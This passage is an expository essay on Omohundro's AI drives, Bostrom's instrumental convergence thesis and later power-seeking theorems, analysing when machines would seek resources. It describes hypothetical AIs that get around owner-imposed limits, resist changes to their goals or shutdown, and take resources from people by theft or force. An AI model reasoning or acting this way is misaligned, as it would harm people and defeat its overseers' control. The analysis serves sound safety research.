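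His paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) sets out the theory behind these predictions, and *The basic AI drives* (2008) is the shorter and better-known version. He called the tendencies *drives* because a system will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them. His case for the drive to acquire resources has six steps.

1. Everything a system does uses space, time, matter or *free energy*, which is energy that can do useful work.
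2. A system with inconsistent preferences or beliefs can use these up and gain nothing by its own standards.
3. A system that can redesign itself will look for such inconsistencies and remove them.
4. A system with none left behaves as though it were maximizing its expected utility.
5. For almost any goal, having more of the four resources lets a system achieve more.
6. So the system will try to get more of them.

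### Driving in circles

Omohundro's example of an inconsistency is an agent that prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If it keeps driving to the city it prefers and each drive takes an hour, it will be back where it started after three hours, having used fuel and gained nothing.

Wicksteed's man with the knife, the shilling and the pamphlet has the same kind of preferences. Such an agent can lose without anyone cheating it. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online article on the same argument, describes the wasted time as an opportunity cost.

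Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. Suppose a gambler thinks a roulette ball has a 60% chance of landing on red and also a 60% chance of landing on black. He will pay up to 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the ball lands on red, and the same for a ticket on black. A bookmaker who sells him both at 60p each collects £1.20 and never pays out more than £1. Omohundro called these "Dutch bets" (the usual name is a Dutch book).

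Animals have inconsistencies too, and evolution removes only some of them. Omohundro remembered a bird that saw its reflection in the bumper of his family's car and took it for a rival. It attacked the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, the ones that ignored them would have had more offspring. But a machine that can inspect its own design can look for weaknesses before anything exposes them.

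### What the axioms say

An action's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. If a chess robot assigns a utility of 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss, then a risky move with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing has an expected utility of 0.6. The robot should prefer that move to a guaranteed draw.

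In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences meet a set of conditions, called *axioms*, chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) lists four of these axioms, which apply to chances of outcomes as well as to guaranteed outcomes.

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
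- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. This rules out the circular trip.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, it will give up a certain draw for a high enough chance of winning, but not for a low enough one.
- **Independence:** if it prefers a win to a draw, it also prefers a coin toss between a win and a loss to a coin toss between a draw and a loss.

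Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends each axiom by describing how an agent that broke it could end up paying for nothing. Bales doubts that this works for continuity. An agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing, and another penny to avoid a chance a thousand times smaller. That may be foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk for its money, so it hasn't accepted a certain loss.

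### A robot that wants to win once

None of the four axioms mentions resources or requires an agent to want more of anything. Suppose a robot has a utility of 1 if it ever wins a game of chess and 0 if it never does. Its expected utility is then its chance of winning at least once, so it ranks its options by that chance.

These preferences satisfy all four axioms. They are complete because any two chances of winning are either equal or one is higher, and transitive because the ordering of numbers is transitive. If one option offers a 90% chance of a win, another 50% and another 10%, some mixtures of the best and worst are better than the middle one and some are worse, as continuity requires. Independence holds because mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, can't reverse which has the higher chance. Yet once the robot has won a game, it prefers no other outcome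 to the one it has.

The table compares this robot with Omohundro's, which wants as many wins as possible. Each game uses one unit of energy, and each robot has an even chance of winning it.

| Energy available | Chance of at least one win | Added by the last unit | Expected number of wins | Added by the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
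| 5 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.5 |

Before its first game, the robot that wants only one win benefits from every extra unit of energy, because it might lose all the games it already has energy to play. Once it wins, which takes two games on average, it can stop and has no more use for energy, although Bostrom thought such a machine might never be completely certain it had succeeded. Omohundro's robot gains half a win on average from the next unit, however many games it has already won.

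Both robots maximize expected utility, so we can't tell which one a machine resembles just from knowing that it does this too. Bales points out more generally that any behaviour fits some utility function, much as the formalists could explain anything a forager did.

### Where the missing premise comes in

Omohundro did state the premise that the axioms leave out, but only as a condition. In the 2007 lecture he wrote that an agent of any kind will have the four drives "if its goals are improved by having more resources". This is an assumption about the agent's goals, and removing inconsistencies does not make it true.

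Omohundro thought the condition held for almost any goal, and mentioned agents that seek money, peace or happiness, play chess or prove theorems. But most of these goals can be either satiable or open-ended. A machine might aim to prove one particular theorem, or as many as it can. Omohundro made the chess robot's goal open-ended by choosing the total number of wins as its utility, and the robot's interest in spaceships depends on that choice.

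How a designer measures success can matter just as much. Omohundro warned that a robot built to maximize the number stored in its own win counter might stop playing chess and raise the number directly. A nine-digit counter would be full at 999,999,999, leaving the robot little to do except protect it. Omohundro recommended defining the goal by what should happen in the world instead. Changing the counter would then no longer help the robot, but it would have a goal it could never finish.

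Omohundro also considered giving machines "goals which intrinsically have built-in limits for resource usage", but thought they would still "feel the pressure, if they can, to increase their resources". That isn't true of the robot that wants to win once, because after it wins, more energy wouldn't help it achieve its goal.

The remark is much more plausible if the limit restricts a machine whose goal is still open-ended. Suppose a robot wants to win as many games as possible, but its owner allows it only 100 units of energy a day. The 101st unit would still help it win, so it has a reason to get around the rule. In the 2008 lecture, Omohundro said that an intelligent system will treat such barriers as problems to solve. For example, if its designers made it feel sick at the thought of changing its own code, it might build another machine to do the forbidden work.

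A designer could instead lower the robot's utility whenever it, or anything acting for it, uses more than 100 units. The robot would then have no reason to want a 101st unit. But the designer would have to define exactly what counts as acting for the robot, and Omohundro had good reason to doubt that people would get every detail right.

Omohundro's four resources serve almost any end more reliably than money does, because they don't depend on other people's acceptance. He said less about what an agent must give up to acquire them. He allowed that an agent can ignore a drive if it has an explicit reason to, and said that the attraction of space depends on a long time horizon. If building a spaceship took as much energy as 500 games, and the ship then brought back enough for one extra game a day, the robot would come out ahead only after 500 days. A robot that its owner will scrap next month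 would therefore play more games if it didn't build the ship.

### Hearts, lungs and memory

Omohundro applied the same economics to a machine's internal design. He compared it to the human body, in which a larger heart pumps more blood but leaves less room for the lungs. The designer should divide the space so that giving a little more to either organ would do equal good. Omohundro called this the *resource balance principle*.

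Omohundro also used the equimarginal rule, which Wicksteed's housekeeper followed with the milk, to decide what a machine should remember. An encounter with a tiger deserves plenty of storage, because what the machine learned might save it later. The machine can compress a less important memory or combine it with others, and forget an experience that will never be relevant again.

The principle covers how a machine should divide the resources it has. It would also apply to the robot that wants one win, which should balance its processors and memory before its first game. More hardware would benefit either robot only if the equal marginal values are above zero, which the principle doesn't establish.

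Although the rule is Wicksteed's, there is no sign that Omohundro took it from him or from Robbins. He mentioned neither man in his lectures. He credited von Neumann and Morgenstern, along with Leonard Savage, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, who extended their theory to cases where nobody knows the true probabilities, such as a horse race. He also noted that economists and ecologists already had versions of the resource balance principle, and anyone who works out how to divide a limited quantity is likely to arrive at it.

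He therefore took from economics a theory of consistent choice under uncertainty, which economists teach separately from the assumption that consumers always want more. He has also recommended a graduate textbook that Andreu Mas-Colell, the economist who studied markets in which some people have had enough, wrote with two co-authors. It introduces non-satiation when it covers consumers and the expected-utility axioms in a later chapter.

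### Which human habits would a machine lose?

Economists call the perfectly consistent agent of their theory *homo economicus*. Omohundro thought it "not a very good model for human behavior" but expected it to describe AI systems much better. David Parkes and Michael Wellman, quoted in Naudé's *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), wrote that AI researchers aim to build "a synthetic homo economicus".

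People differ from homo economicus in two ways that are easy to confuse. Sometimes they make choices that are mistakes by their own standards, and sometimes they want things that a textbook consumer doesn't. Omohundro's argument gives a machine a reason to correct its mistakes, but not to change what it wants.

| Behaviour | Mistake by the agent's own standards? | What correcting it would do |
|---|---|---|
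| Driving in circles | Yes | Save time and fuel |
| Stopping each day at $200 | Usually | Bring in slightly more for the same hours |
| Earning chocolates that nobody can eat or take home | Yes | Reduce acquisition |
| Working less after winning a lottery | No | (nothing to correct) |
| Wanting $10 million and no more | No | (nothing to correct) |
| Hoarding coins for their own sake | No | (nothing to correct) |

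Making a machine more rational does not necessarily make it seek more resources. The people who earned too many chocolates would have earned fewer if they had thought more clearly, and a machine with a goal that can be fully met should stop sooner as it gets better at noticing that it has finished.

Omohundro's account of self-improvement strengthens this point. He argued that a machine will protect its utility function from almost any change, because a later version with different goals would act against its present ones. A chess robot will resist anyone who tries to make it play checkers too, since it would then play less chess. For the same reason, a robot that wants to win once should resist becoming one that wants to win as often as possible. Self-improvement therefore can't supply the missing premise, because it preserves satiable goals just as it preserves open-ended ones.

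A lottery winner's free time is a harder case, because a machine may never have had free time as an end and would then keep working where she would stop. Omohundro was probably right that machines could fit the simplest economic models better than people do, but in this example the machine fits better because it has fewer ends, which doesn't depend on how rational it is.

Correcting mistakes also takes resources. Omohundro said that a machine has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive". Suppose an inconsistency makes the robot miss one win a year, and finding it would take as much computing as 50 wins. A robot that expects to run for only ten years would win more games by leaving it alone. Naudé points out that machines, like people, have limited time and computing power, so they can't evaluate every option. Bales adds that exactly maximizing expected utility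 is computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes enough possible states of the world, though the agent might still come close.

Bales doubts that much effort will go into making machines perfectly consistent. A swindler can profit from an agent's circular preferences only if he knows about them and controls something the agent wants, and he could often lie to it instead. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can lead to circular choices even if every director is consistent. American corporations, which Omohundro used as examples of agents devoted to acquisition, can therefore be good at getting resources without being perfect expected-utility maximizers.

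An inconsistent machine might not want to be repaired. The agent that drives in circles would have to give up at least one of its preferences, such as the one for Palo Alto over Berkeley. The repaired agent might then prefer Berkeley and use fuel to drive there from Palo Alto, even though the original would consider Berkeley worse. Bales concludes only that pressure to avoid exploitation will push machines closer to expected-utility maximization, mostly in situations they are likely to meet.

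An open-ended goal can be a weakness in itself. In *The Ruin of Homo Oeconomicus*, van der Rijt proves that a perfectly rational agent can be led to choose an activity guaranteed to ruin it if, and only if, its utility has no upper limit. For example, suppose a robot has enough energy for 100 certain wins, and someone offers to toss a coin that will either triple its energy or take all of it. The average result is 150 wins, so the robot accepts. It accepts every later offer for the same reason, but after ten tosses it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having any energy left.

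To remove this vulnerability, a machine would have to limit its utility, and Omohundro expected it to resist doing so. With that limit, the machine might still always want more, like the earlier agent whose utility rose towards 1 without reaching it, but further gains would rarely be worth much effort or risk.

### Taking instead of buying

Omohundro's chess robot can get resources without paying for them, unlike the consumers of economic theory. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he wrote that a system will be motivated to take what others own "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", depending on what works. The robot might rob a bank for money to buy books and hire tutors. Its utility function counts only games of chess, so it has no reason to avoid harming people unless doing so would make it win fewer games.

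This makes it far more important whether an agent is satiable. A small budget can hide the difference between a shopper with limited wants and one who always wants more. If they could take whatever they liked, only the one with limited wants would eventually stop. A satiable agent might still steal, however, if it couldn't get enough honestly or if theft was cheaper.

A buyer normally has to pay at least what goods are worth to their owner, but a thief can ignore the owner's loss and has to weigh only the effort of taking them and the risk of punishment. The premise that acquiring more is worthwhile is therefore more likely to hold for an agent that others can't resist or punish.

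Omohundro suggested that a weaker system could defend itself by *energy encryption*, storing its free energy in a scrambled form that only it has the key to unscramble. If a stronger system attacks, the weaker one throws away the key and the energy becomes useless. Suppose the weaker system has 100 units of energy and an attack uses 10. The attacker would gain 90 without encryption but lose 10 with it, so it would do better to buy the encrypted energy for, say, 60 and gain 40.

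The defence works only if the attacker believes its victim will destroy the key. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with the idea that a system might sometimes benefit from changing its utility function to value retribution, provided it could show others the change. This is one of the few exceptions he allowed to the rule that machines will protect their original goals.

### An economy ruled by power

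*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models what happens when agents can take things from each other. Gans, an economist, borrowed Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. He placed it in a *jungle economy*, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had invented as an alternative to the market. Each agent in the jungle has a certain strength and can take everything that weaker agents own. Using strength takes no resources, and the weak can't join forces.

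If the AI is stronger than every human, and would still benefit from more even after it had everything, the only equilibrium is that it takes everything. Gans calls this the essence of the paperclip argument. The argument needs both conditions, because an AI that wanted less than the total would leave some for humans, however strong it was.

In a more realistic version of the model, the AI starts with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. Human strengths run from 0 to 1, and an AI of strength *y* can rob everyone weaker than *y*. It keeps adding strength as long as the next person it could rob has more resources than it would spend on the extra strength. If that is true for every person up to the strongest, the AI will take everything.

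Suppose people own a total of 100 units of resources, spread evenly, so an AI of strength *y* can take 100*y*. The table shows what the AI does under different assumptions about its goal and the cost of strength.

| What the AI wants | Cost of strength *y* | Share of people it robs | Resources taken | Left after paying for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 40*y*² | 100% | 100 | 60 |
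| As many paperclips as possible | 80*y*² | 62.5% | 62.5 | 31.25 |
| Paperclips that need only 20 units | 40*y*² | 22% | 21.9 | 20 |

When building strength takes many resources, even an AI that always wants more paperclips stops before it has robbed everyone. The AI with a limited goal stops much earlier, but it still robs more than a fifth of the population. The AI has to build each increase in strength from resources it has already taken. Since it begins with nothing, it can get started only if robbing the weakest people takes almost no resources.

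Gans then made the further assumptions that an AI can become stronger only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Under these assumptions, he proved that the paperclip AI will never switch on such a specialist, because it would face the same problem with the specialist that people face with the paperclip AI. The specialist would use everything it could get to become more powerful, including the paperclip AI's own resources, and no paperclips would be made.

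It would still switch on a research specialist, which can't take anything from it. So it would find better ways to make paperclips, but would have to trade for its materials.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that self-improvement means creating a separate agent with different goals. Gans acknowledged that the paperclip argument would work again if an AI could itself become more powerful and keep its original goal. Omohundro expected machines to do this by making their goals explicit and checking every change against them. Gans also considered whether the paperclip AI could build a specialist that wanted to hand over whatever it took. He doubted it, because the specialist might never be sure it had enough power and could keep using resources to gain more.

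Even if Gans is right about the paperclip AI, a person might switch on a power-seeking AI deliberately or by mistake. He also went too far in concluding that people can't be worse off if the AI has to trade. If it buys most of the country's steel, the sellers will benefit, but anyone who wants a car will have to pay more.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, similarly argues that an AI that could improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, so self-improvement is less likely than most people assume. If so, machines might keep many of the inconsistencies that Omohundro expected them to remove. But they could still seek resources, because a chess robot doesn't have to redesign itself to discover that it wins more games with more computers.

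## Bostrom's resource thesis and its formal successors

Four years after Omohundro's paper on AI drives, Bostrom restated the idea as a claim about reasons. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that hardly anyone has a drive to fill in a tax return, but people with very different goals do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of those goals.

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

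The range of goals has to be wide because of a second thesis, *orthogonality*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at predicting, planning and choosing means, so a highly intelligent machine might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on Boracay. On this view, we can't assume that machines' goals will become more modest as their intelligence increases.

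### Accumulating without neighbours

People usually seek far more than they need to survive. Bostrom thought comfort and convenience explained part of this, and social motives such as status, friends and influence explained a great deal of it. Some people also want money for altruistic projects or expensive private ones.

Bostrom's argument for accumulation depends on two effects of technology, not on human motives, so it applies even to a machine with nobody to impress. He rejected the conclusion that, because social motives explain so much, such a machine might be content with enough computing power to run its own mind and perhaps a virtual world.

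Mature technology would make resources more useful, because a machine could turn matter and energy into whatever served its goal, much as a household uses money to buy what it needs. It could build computers to think faster or run for longer, as well as backup systems and defences.

The other effect is that resources become easier to get. Bostrom imagined *von Neumann probes*, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. An agent that launched one successful probe could gradually colonize much of the observable universe using little more of its own resources than that probe required. It might then be worth collecting even resources that were of very little use to the agent.

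Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources, for example to work out how to run the planet better or to build stronger defences around it. Each addition would help much less than the one before. Bostrom thought the agent might still keep acquiring resources indefinitely, because each addition would also be easier to acquire than the last.

He also considered impatient agents. Suppose an agent values anything a century away at a tenth of its value today, and launching a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 20 units a century later. At launch those 20 units are worth 2, so the probe is worthwhile. If the launch is ten centuries away, the resources used and gained are both worth ten billion times less today, but the gain is still worth twice what the launch uses. Impatience therefore doesn't end a worthwhile expansion. It can prevent an expansion from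 starting, though, because a probe that brought in only 5 units would be worth 0.5 at launch and the agent would never send it.

Bostrom made his strongest claims about a *singleton*, an agent with no serious rivals. An agent that arrives after others have claimed everything may find nothing left to colonize. If an agent suspects it has powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate its choice in ways that Bostrom admitted nobody fully understood.

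### Thirty-two paperclips

Technology can make resources useful for almost any goal and easy to collect, but it doesn't make every goal open-ended. Bostrom dealt with satiable goals in a footnote about an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would add less confidence than the last, but an agent that maximizes its chance of success would keep checking as long as it had no better use for its resources.

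Whether the agent ever stops seeking resources depends on how much it loses by getting each extra unit. Suppose it is certain to fail with no resources, and each unit halves its remaining chance of failure. Suppose also that the act of getting each unit lowers its chance of success by 0.05, perhaps because someone may notice and switch it off.

| Units | Chance of success before costs | Added by the last unit | Chance of success after costs |
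|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.719 |

The agent stops at four units, because a fifth would add 0.031 and cost 0.05. If units cost nothing, it never stops, since every unit adds something.

Even a very small cost stops the agent fairly soon. At 0.001 per unit it stops at nine units, and at one in a million it stops at nineteen. So when the cost falls by a factor of 50,000, from 0.05 to one in a million, the agent acquires less than five times as much.

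This limits how far Bostrom's point about falling costs applies to satiable goals. If the first unit costs 0.05 and each later one costs 10% less than the one before, the agent still stops at four units. For the agent to keep acquiring units forever, the cost has to fall about as fast as the benefit, for example by halving with every unit.

But this agent has a reason to avoid something only if it lowers the chance of 32 paperclips, so it has no reason to avoid losing free time, for example. Bostrom's footnote is therefore right about an agent that has no other end and can gather resources in complete safety.

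A second end would change this, even if the agent cared about it very little. A designer could make the agent treat using each unit as equally bad as a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and it would stop at nineteen units. The difficulty, as with Omohundro's robot, is defining what counts as the agent's own use.

A designer could also try Simon's satisficing and build an agent that accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of success. If getting resources is safe, four units are enough to meet that standard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, doubt that satisficing would be reliable, because the agent could also meet its standard by building a second, very powerful machine to do the job. Simon's hungry animal took the nearest food it could see, so it had no reason to choose an extravagant plan. A machine that searches through plans in some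 other order might find an extravagant one first and have no reason to look further.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to turn Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments into theorems. Their model divides the universe into regions.

1. Each region is in some state, such as "forest" or "covered in solar panels".
2. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in every region. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there.
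3. Each action may change the state of its region, and may use up resources or produce new ones.
4. The agent gives each region's final state a number, and its utility is the sum of those numbers.
5. It chooses the sequence of actions with the highest total.

The model's resources include more than matter and energy. A machine tool is a resource that lets the agent turn steel into engines, and a spaceship is one that lets it act in regions it couldn't reach before.

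Suppose the agent is *indifferent* to one region, meaning its utility doesn't depend on what happens there. We can think of this as the region where people live. Suppose also that the region offers what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions that produces new resources without permanently using any up. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it.

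"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves that if an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, and could use resources from it to do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region. Let *u* be the most the agent can achieve elsewhere without those resources. Some plan that takes them achieves more than *u* elsewhere, and the agent's indifference means it loses nothing by what it does to the region. So no plan that takes nothing from the region can be best.

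A further theorem covers an agent that cares slightly about the region. Suppose it can achieve a utility of 50 elsewhere without the region's resources and 60 with them. If the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth 3 to it, it will still take resources. If that difference is worth 12, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent may or may not leave the region alone.

These theorems prove only that the agent takes *something*, which is a weaker claim than the paper's summary that intelligent agents will tend to seize all available resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares used an example they called the Bit Universe to show an agent taking almost everything in a region.

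Every region in the Bit Universe is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it doesn't care about the four-bit region where people live. The table shows how many of those bits it has a reason to burn, depending on how many 0s are left to change elsewhere.

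| 0s left to change elsewhere | People's bits it has a reason to burn | People's bits it has no use for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that the agent will burn all the bits in such a region, or all but one, if there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as a region has bits. This condition is the small universe's version of the premise that wants are never fully met. An agent with only one 0 left to change would burn one bit and have no use for the other three, though it would have no reason to protect them either.

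An agent that cares about the region where people live won't necessarily protect it. If the agent wants 1s there as well as elsewhere, it will change nearly every 0 in the region into a 1 or burn it for energy, regardless of the arrangement the people preferred.

The model also makes acquisition easier because the agent can act in every region at once and, since only the final state matters, loses nothing by waiting. Unlike Robbins's Crusoe, who had to take time from the parrot to dig potatoes, this agent never has to choose where to spend its time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant in space that powerful machines would leave people alone. They reply that even if resources are abundant elsewhere, the agent will take the Earth's as well, unless taking them uses up more than it yields. Those resources include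 sunlight, of which every square metre of land receives about ten million joules a day.

This is a good reply if the agent can do both. An agent that wanted to finish soon might start with the asteroids and be done before it was worth going to Earth. Gallow gives a similar example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible. Any time it spends gathering resources delays the milk.

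### Bargaining or fighting

In the regions model, people are only part of the environment. The agent trades with them or uses force, depending on which yields more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that trade would protect people only while the agent was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had examined the period before a machine reaches that point, when it might defeat people but can't be confident of it. He argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening then because an attack is less likely to succeed and the machine has less motive to attempt one. By attacking, it would give up whatever it could get by cooperating. Its decision depends on how it values cooperation, a successful attack and a failed attack.

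Suppose there is a total of 100 units of resources. A machine that attacks gets all of them if it wins and none if it loses. People offer it a certain number of units if it cooperates. One machine values each unit equally. Another has diminishing returns and values *r* units at √*r*. A third needs 20 units and has no use for more. The table shows how likely victory must be for each machine to prefer attacking.

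| Machine | Offered 10 units | Offered 20 units | Offered 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values every unit equally | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Diminishing returns | 32% | 45% | 63% |
| Needs only 20 units | 50% | Never attacks | Never attacks |

The machine with diminishing returns always wants more, but it is much easier to keep at peace than the first machine, because the last 80 units are worth only a little more to it than the first 20, and it would have to risk those 20 to get them.

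Shulman suggested that if people can't make AI systems reliably safe, they could at least build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. He also proposed that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a machine gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning. If the machine sees only a 50% chance that people will keep their promise, cooperation is worth half as much to it, and every percentage in the table halves. The machine that needs 20 units would then attack if its chance of winning were above 50%.

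This reasoning also makes the 32-paperclip agent less alarming. Suppose it already has a 99.99% chance of success, and conquering the world would let it run enough tests to be certain. If a failed attack meant no paperclips, it would attack only if it was more than 99.99% sure of winning. Bostrom's argument that it would want more resources still holds, but it would take hardly any risk to get them, so it is dangerous mainly when nobody could stop it.

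### Goals chosen at random

The Bit Universe agent has one kind of goal, but the resource argument is supposed to hold for almost any goal. To test that claim, we need a way to count goals.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) studies *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between states and earns a reward in each. Suppose that an agent that lets someone switch it off ends in one state, while an agent that stays on can choose among three others. If we know nothing about the rewards, the four states are symmetric, each equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. The paper proves that, in environments with enough symmetry of this kind, most reward functions make it best to keep options open.

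Thorstad examines both this result and the regions model in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. According to Tarsney, Thorstad argues that the theorems do not show what they are meant to show, and in particular give no strong support to fears of catastrophe. Tarsney values the theorems but thinks they assume too much about the agent's goals or surroundings to establish anything about agents in general.

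In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tried to assume as little as possible. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, who assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. He picks these numbers at random and independently, with the same average for every outcome and an equal chance of falling a given distance above or below it. He then asks what Sia would choose.

In a single decision between two acts with different outcomes, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is taking all the steel in the country and the other is dancing the Macarena. With three or more acts, she can be more likely to choose some than others, but with exactly three, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each.

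When Gallow also assumed that the random numbers follow the same bell curve, he found that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act is sure to lead to one outcome, she may love that outcome or hate it. An act that could lead to any of a hundred outcomes will probably average out near the middle, so it is less often the best or the worst choice. In one example with three acts, she chose the most predictable 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%. Gallow saw no reason to think that acquiring resources is especially predictable, and inventing new technology is probably less predictable than most things.

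Another bias appears when one decision leads to others. Suppose Sia will see five prizes, one a day, and can take only one. She takes the first only if she likes it best of the five. The chance of that is 20%, so there is an 80% chance that she waits. Gallow also found that in many cases she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them.

Gallow warned against equating waiting for a better prize with gathering resources, although money also lets its owner choose later. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so Sia tends to favour it if her desires are random, even though it may kill her.

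A critic objected that none of Gallow's models contained anything like the actions on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that he had meant to prove things about every model, not any particular one. In the same discussion, he wrote that two biases work in opposite directions when a plan involves seeking power. More plans begin with a step that opens up later choices, which favors taking that step, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the decision under discussion.

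Gallow's results depend heavily on the independence of the random numbers. Learning that Sia loves a world with ten paperclips tells us nothing about how she feels about a world with eleven. But people build machines to win games, prove theorems or answer questions, and a machine with such a goal will rank many worlds by the same feature. If that feature is a total with no upper limit, resources will help far more often than Gallow's coin-toss result suggests. Gallow acknowledged that training a machine for a task probably makes it more likely to want to do that task, but he set this aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms.

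Gallow also criticized the claim that costs fall as intelligence rises. A cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that resources will cost a superintelligence little is already assuming something about its desires. This is a fair point about a machine that dislikes launching probes, but it has less force against Bostrom's main claim that a machine with better technology uses less energy and material to get the same amount back.

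### When more options are always better

Tarsney reached a more favourable conclusion, partly because he describes outcomes differently. Gallow lets Sia care about how a result came about, so a world where she writes a poem with stolen computers and a world where she writes the same poem without them have separate random values. In Tarsney's framework, an agent can reach the same outcome by different routes, and its utility depends only on the outcome. Taking the computers therefore can't make an agent worse off if it can still produce every outcome it could before.

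He measures power by the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. He then draws the agent's utility function at random, under three conditions. The draw must not favour any outcome over another, it must not rule out any range of utilities, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

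Tarsney compares two positions an agent could choose between, using four different senses in which one might give it more power than the other.

| What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Is more likely than not to choose it |
| Room to improve on every lottery the other offers, in any direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
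| Every lottery the other offers once some outcomes have swapped places, and at least one more | Is at least as likely as not to choose it |
| Room to improve in any direction on all those swapped lotteries | Is more likely than not to choose it |

The second row most closely matches the resource argument. Suppose an agent will produce a poem, a bridge or a proof, and without more computers each outcome has a one-third chance whatever the agent does. With more computers, it can raise the chance of any one of them to a half, leaving a quarter for each of the others. The computers therefore help the agent whichever outcome it wants most. It would also run some risk to get them, so the result also covers resources that are risky to acquire.

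But the second row never applies to an agent that can already get its favourite outcome for certain. If there is room to improve in every direction, every outcome must still have some chance of happening, so the agent can't yet be sure of success. Tarsney's strongest result therefore works the same way as Bostrom's reply about paperclips. Even an agent with a satiable goal benefits from more power while it has any doubt about success, though the theorem doesn't quantify the benefit.

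Gallow anticipated results of this kind and thought them uninteresting, because if power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is obviously useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary and that they hardly ever fit real choices, since gaining one option usually means losing another. He compares them to the well-known theorem that free information never hurts an agent that maximizes expected utility, which is worth knowing even though information is rarely free.

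Tarsney proved that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents choose. A version of his example has four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's chance to a half, leaving the rest with a sixth each.

| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule one out | Expected utility if it can favour one |
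|---|---|---|
| Happy with any of three outcomes | 1 | 0.83 |
| Happy with only one | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. We can't tell which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

The ranking problem matters less when an agent could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than that for any agent, and coming very close to it is nearly as good. So Tarsney thinks the argument is most predictive for a machine that has a real chance of controlling almost everything, wouldn't lose too much by trying, and doesn't already have very good prospects otherwise. The argument may predict little in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet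 private life.

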